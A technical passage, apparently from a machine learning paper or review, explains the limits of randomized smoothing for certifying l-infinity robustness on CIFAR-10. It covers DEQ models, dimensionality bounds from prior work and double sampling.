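Certifying an l-infinity radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 through an l2 certificate requires an l2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies of each image cannot certify a radius that large. With σ = 1.0, the large DEQ certified 15% of images at l2 radius 1.5, so it can certify at most 15% at 1.74, compared with an average of 35% for CerDEQ.

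A different kind of noise would not help much, because the same 1/√d factor limits a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each pixel. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, using a classifier that looks only at the sum of all pixels. Raising every pixel by ε raises the sum by dε, but the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d. A change of about σ/√d per pixel is therefore enough to change the majority vote.

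For example, on CIFAR-10 with two labels, p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, Gaussian noise certifies an l-infinity radius of 2.9/255. The bound of Kumar and colleagues limits the certified radius to at most 5.1/255 for any noise in this class with the same σ.

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) extended the limitation to noise that is not independent between pixels, in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. To guarantee a fixed l-infinity radius for every base classifier, the noise variance in at least 99% of the pixels must grow in proportion to d. Since pixel values have a fixed range, the noise eventually obscures the image. They conclude that smoothing with Gaussian noise and dividing the l2 radius by √d is almost optimal.

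Higher resolution could in principle compensate for the factor of √d lost in converting an l2 radius to an l-infinity radius. If an image has twice the width and height, averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the noise. The classifier can then tolerate twice the σ, which doubles the l2 radius. Since √d also doubles, the l-infinity radius stays the same. But *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) notes that certified l2 radii have not grown on datasets with larger images.

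These limits apply to certificates that use only the label probabilities under one noise distribution, so *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) leaves open whether more information about the base classifier could give larger radii. Double sampling gets this information from a second noise distribution. No published work seems to have tried it on a DEQ, where the extra samples would require even more fixed-point solves.
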